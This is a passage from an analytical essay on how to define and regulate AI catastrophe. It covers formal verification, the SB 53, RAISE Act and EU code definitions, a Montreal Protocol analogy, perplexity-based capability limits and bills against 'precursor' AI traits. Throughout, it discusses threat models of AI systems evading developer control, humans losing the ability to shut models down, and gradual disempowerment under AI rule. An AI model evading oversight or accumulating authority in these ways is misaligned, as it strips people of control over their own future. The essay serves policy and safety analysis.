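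But this calculation leaves out the world model. seL4's proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and in 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many processors read memory they shouldn't have had access to. The proof was still valid, but one of its assumptions was false on those processors. A society of eight billion people is far harder to model than a processor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that such methods could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Proofs have become cheaper since then, which removes one obstacle, but there is still no good enough world model.

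The argument that the hard part is saying what must not happen is much stronger for permanent disempowerment than for extinction. A specification against extinction could be a single line requiring that the number of living humans never fall below a billion. (An AI system that kept a billion people in cages would satisfy it, so nobody should use it alone.) The hard part would be building a model that predicts how an AI system's actions affect everyone on Earth. For permanent disempowerment, we don't have even a one-line specification.

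A specification also protects people only from the systems it covers. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A careful company's system would refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen also sees a lasting imbalance between the clear goal of understanding reality as deeply as possible and the goal of alignment, which depends on "constantly shifting definitions based on social consensus".

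### An institute for definitions

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced in September that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). The institute will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI and encourage ways of reducing them, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026).

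MAISI's announced aims mostly concern AI systems, not what would count as doom. In the talk abstract *AI Safety and Mathematics*, Tsimerman asks what it means for an AI system to be safe, and treats even avoiding catastrophic consequences as an extremely complicated design problem. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he also asks how to look at the numbers inside a neural network and work out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Answering that would help test systems against the specification, whatever that turned out to be. MAISI's first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no results to judge yet. It plans to publish quickly, through lecture notes and blogs where necessary, and Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened.

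Gowers, who sits on the institute's scientific advisory panel, reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than a better theoretical foundation, especially in the short term. Tsimerman's case for the institute is that every kind of help is worth having. That is a sensible reason to fund work on definitions, but it is weaker than the claim that defining the outcome is a large share of the work of preventing it.

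### What the law counts as catastrophe

Legislators have to act before mathematicians agree on a definition, and several have already written down what they want AI companies to prevent. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

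| Rule | How much harm | By what route |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
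| New York's RAISE Act, as enacted | Essentially the same as California's | Essentially the same as California's |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

New York's legislature had passed a bill with a threshold of 100 people. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought most of its definitions into line with California's. The threshold of 50 is far below what people mean by doom, which makes sense for a rule meant to work early. A company required to plan against 51 deaths has to consider many of the same dangers as one planning against extinction.

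The American definitions would do fairly well on Howard's clarity test for the size of the harm, but they are much vaguer about its likelihood. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident without giving a probability, so two companies could agree about everything an AI model might do and still disagree about whether the risk is large enough to count.

Requiring a single incident also excludes some very large harms. If AI systems caused a hundred separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die, but no accident would reach the threshold. The definition could also exclude permanent AI rule under which people lived comfortably, because it might involve no deaths or damage. California's list includes "evading control", but only as a cause of deaths, injuries or lost property.

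The EU code comes closer to covering disempowerment, because it treats losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model as a risk in itself. But people could also lose influence to models that work as their owners intend, if governments and companies come to depend on them. The code also tells companies to look for further risks, including risks to society as a whole, which could cover a slow loss of influence if a company chooses to include it.

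A definition can also fail by describing the wrong AI systems. California counts a model as "frontier" only if its developer used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company released in 2026 needed fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counts operations as the law does, those models fall outside the category legislators wrote for them, and an exact threshold that looked sensible in 2025 partly stopped working within about a year. The law provides for annual advice on updating its definitions, starting in January 2027, so the threshold can be corrected.

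### Eight chemicals

The ozone agreements are a test of how much a definition can achieve, because governments defined the harm in one and the cause in another. The Vienna Convention of 1985 defined the "adverse effects" of damage to the ozone layer as changes with significant harmful effects on human health, ecosystems or useful materials. Even a clairvoyant would need to know what "significant" meant to tell whether such effects had occurred. The convention did not require anyone to cut production.

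The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Its original list of controlled substances had eight entries, five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons. Each had a number for how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country's total for each group of chemicals was

$$\sum_i m_i \times w_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the mass of substance $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. A tonne of halon-1301, with a weight of 10, counted as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end it altogether, and they added other chemicals to the list.

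The Montreal Protocol worked without defining how thin the ozone layer would have to become to count as a catastrophe. It only had to specify which chemicals it covered. Its success is good evidence for the value of defining a cause exactly, rather than an outcome. Outsiders could also check compliance. In 2018, scientists analyzing air samples reported that someone was releasing new CFC-11. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell.

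The negotiators could write such a list because chemists already understood the mechanism. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had explained in 1974 how CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy ozone. Researchers still lack such an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. The list was also a small part of the work. Chemical companies had to find substitutes, rich countries had to help poorer ones pay for the change, and governments had to agree on how fast to move.

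Even this list had gaps. Some companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments added those only in 2016. Nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone, still isn't on the list. The negotiators could add a chemical every few years because the atmosphere changed slowly. Nielsen lists the protocol among the precedents people cite for dealing with AI's dangers as they arise, but he doubts that it applies to AI, which may improve too fast for institutions to adapt.

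### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI proposed something like Montreal's list for AI, with a single entry, in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. The essay describes the outcome OpenAI wants in broad terms such as "individual agency" and humanity's control over its own future. It then proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The complaint is fair if a company can move the limit whenever it judges its own safeguards sufficient, but less fair if someone else judges them.

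The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then over $N$ fragments

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

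A lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. That is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, where perplexity is the number of equally likely continuations that would give the same uncertainty. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to go below a given loss until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

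Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. It is a single number, and a company can calculate it before a model has learnt to act as an assistant or an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric. He quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who thinks it improves on counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. California's threshold is based on computing power, so it doesn't account for such gains in efficiency.

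Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining why a limit on loss alone would work poorly. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit at 0.90 would have treated them the same, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

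The measure is also easy to game. Each company calculates its loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable, and outsiders can't check them by taking samples as they could with CFC-11. A company near the limit could pick harder code for the test, or leave useful material out of pretraining and teach it later, without making its AI less capable. Chemical companies looked for substitutes too, but those had to do less damage to ozone to escape the list, whereas an AI company can meet a limit on perplexity with a model that is just as dangerous.

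More measures would make this harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. But these measures also need definitions. If a person chose the research question and an AI system did the rest, two companies could disagree about how much of the project the AI performed.

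All these proposals are attempts to track what Sienicki and Sienicki call the capability–control gap:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

the difference at time $t$ between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. Perplexity is a candidate for the first quantity. OpenAI's plan needs the second just as much, since its limits rise only when monitoring improves, and a limit tied to a badly chosen milestone would rise too early however exact the perplexity figure was.

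### Precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would put the limit into criminal law. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and AI systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits. Listing precursors matters because a law against superintelligence alone might take effect only when a superintelligence existed, and by then it might be too late to enforce.

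The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI systems that people already use. Suppose, for example, that one trait were the ability to improve the software that trains AI. Anthropic says AI has already begun to automate more of the work of building its successors, so this wording would cover products now on sale. Adding "without human direction" would exempt them, but a developer could then comply by having an employee click "approve" once a day.

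Supporters of the ban can reply that if today's systems are already precursors, the law is meant to cover them. The two sides would then be disagreeing about how close present AI is to something dangerous. Better wording can keep a law from covering a spreadsheet by accident, but it can't settle how close a system that does half of a laboratory's research is to causing a disaster.

Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Kaplan also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". They probably disagree about how much oversight would be enough, and about much else. But both can act on recursive self-improvement without first deciding whether comfortable life under AI rule, which it might lead to, would count as doom.

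### The catastrophe or the steps

Governments similarly dealt with nuclear weapons without ever agreeing on how many cities a war would have to destroy to end civilisation. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals, which required no such definition. In 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty had to define those missiles exactly, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

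This record refutes the claim that people must define a catastrophe before they can act against it. It is weaker evidence that such action prevents catastrophe, because luck may partly explain why no nuclear war has happened. Vague terms can also lead to disputes over what is banned. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, bans any nuclear explosion without defining the term, and American officials have since accused Russia of conducting tiny tests that the United States considers forbidden.

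Biologists recently stopped at a step in the same way. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, and some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise them. According to Nielsen, researchers who had been working towards some of the basic parts published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They could say exactly what they would not build, and they didn't first have to settle whether the result would have been extinction or only the loss of many species.

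A rule about steps works best when most routes to disaster pass through the same step. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of its own pathway, but that any claim about the total risk requires looking at the other pathways too. Suppose the probability that AI causes extinction is 4% through runaway self-improvement, 3% through engineered diseases and 3% through war, with no overlap. A ban that removed three quarters of the self-improvement risk would cut the total from 10% to 7%. If the ban also pushed developers towards something that doubled the risk from engineered diseases, the total would return to 10%.

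Choosing which step to block therefore requires conditional forecasts of the risk under each rule and some idea of the outcome, though not a perfect definition. Someone who wants to avoid extinction can compare these totals without deciding what else counts as doom. She also doesn't have to describe the dangerous machine, so MacIntyre's wheel example doesn't rule out the comparison.

Slow disempowerment is different because no single step has to look dangerous. A city might let an AI system set its bus timetables, then draft its budget, then choose whom to hire, and a law against the first step would not be sensible. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, authority passes to AI first, and the transfer becomes irreversible only at the end. To intervene before then, someone has to decide how much loss of human influence is too much, which is most of what a definition of disempowerment would have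 to include. In this case, the claim that defining the outcome is a large part of preventing it looks right.

A city could start with the last stage and require that its staff be able to run every service without the AI system within a month, with a drill every two years to check. That requirement is exact enough to test, build for and put in a contract. The drills would show whether staff could still run the buses, but not whether the council had stopped rejecting the AI's recommendations. A council that hadn't rejected one in ten years might reasonably answer that they had all been good.
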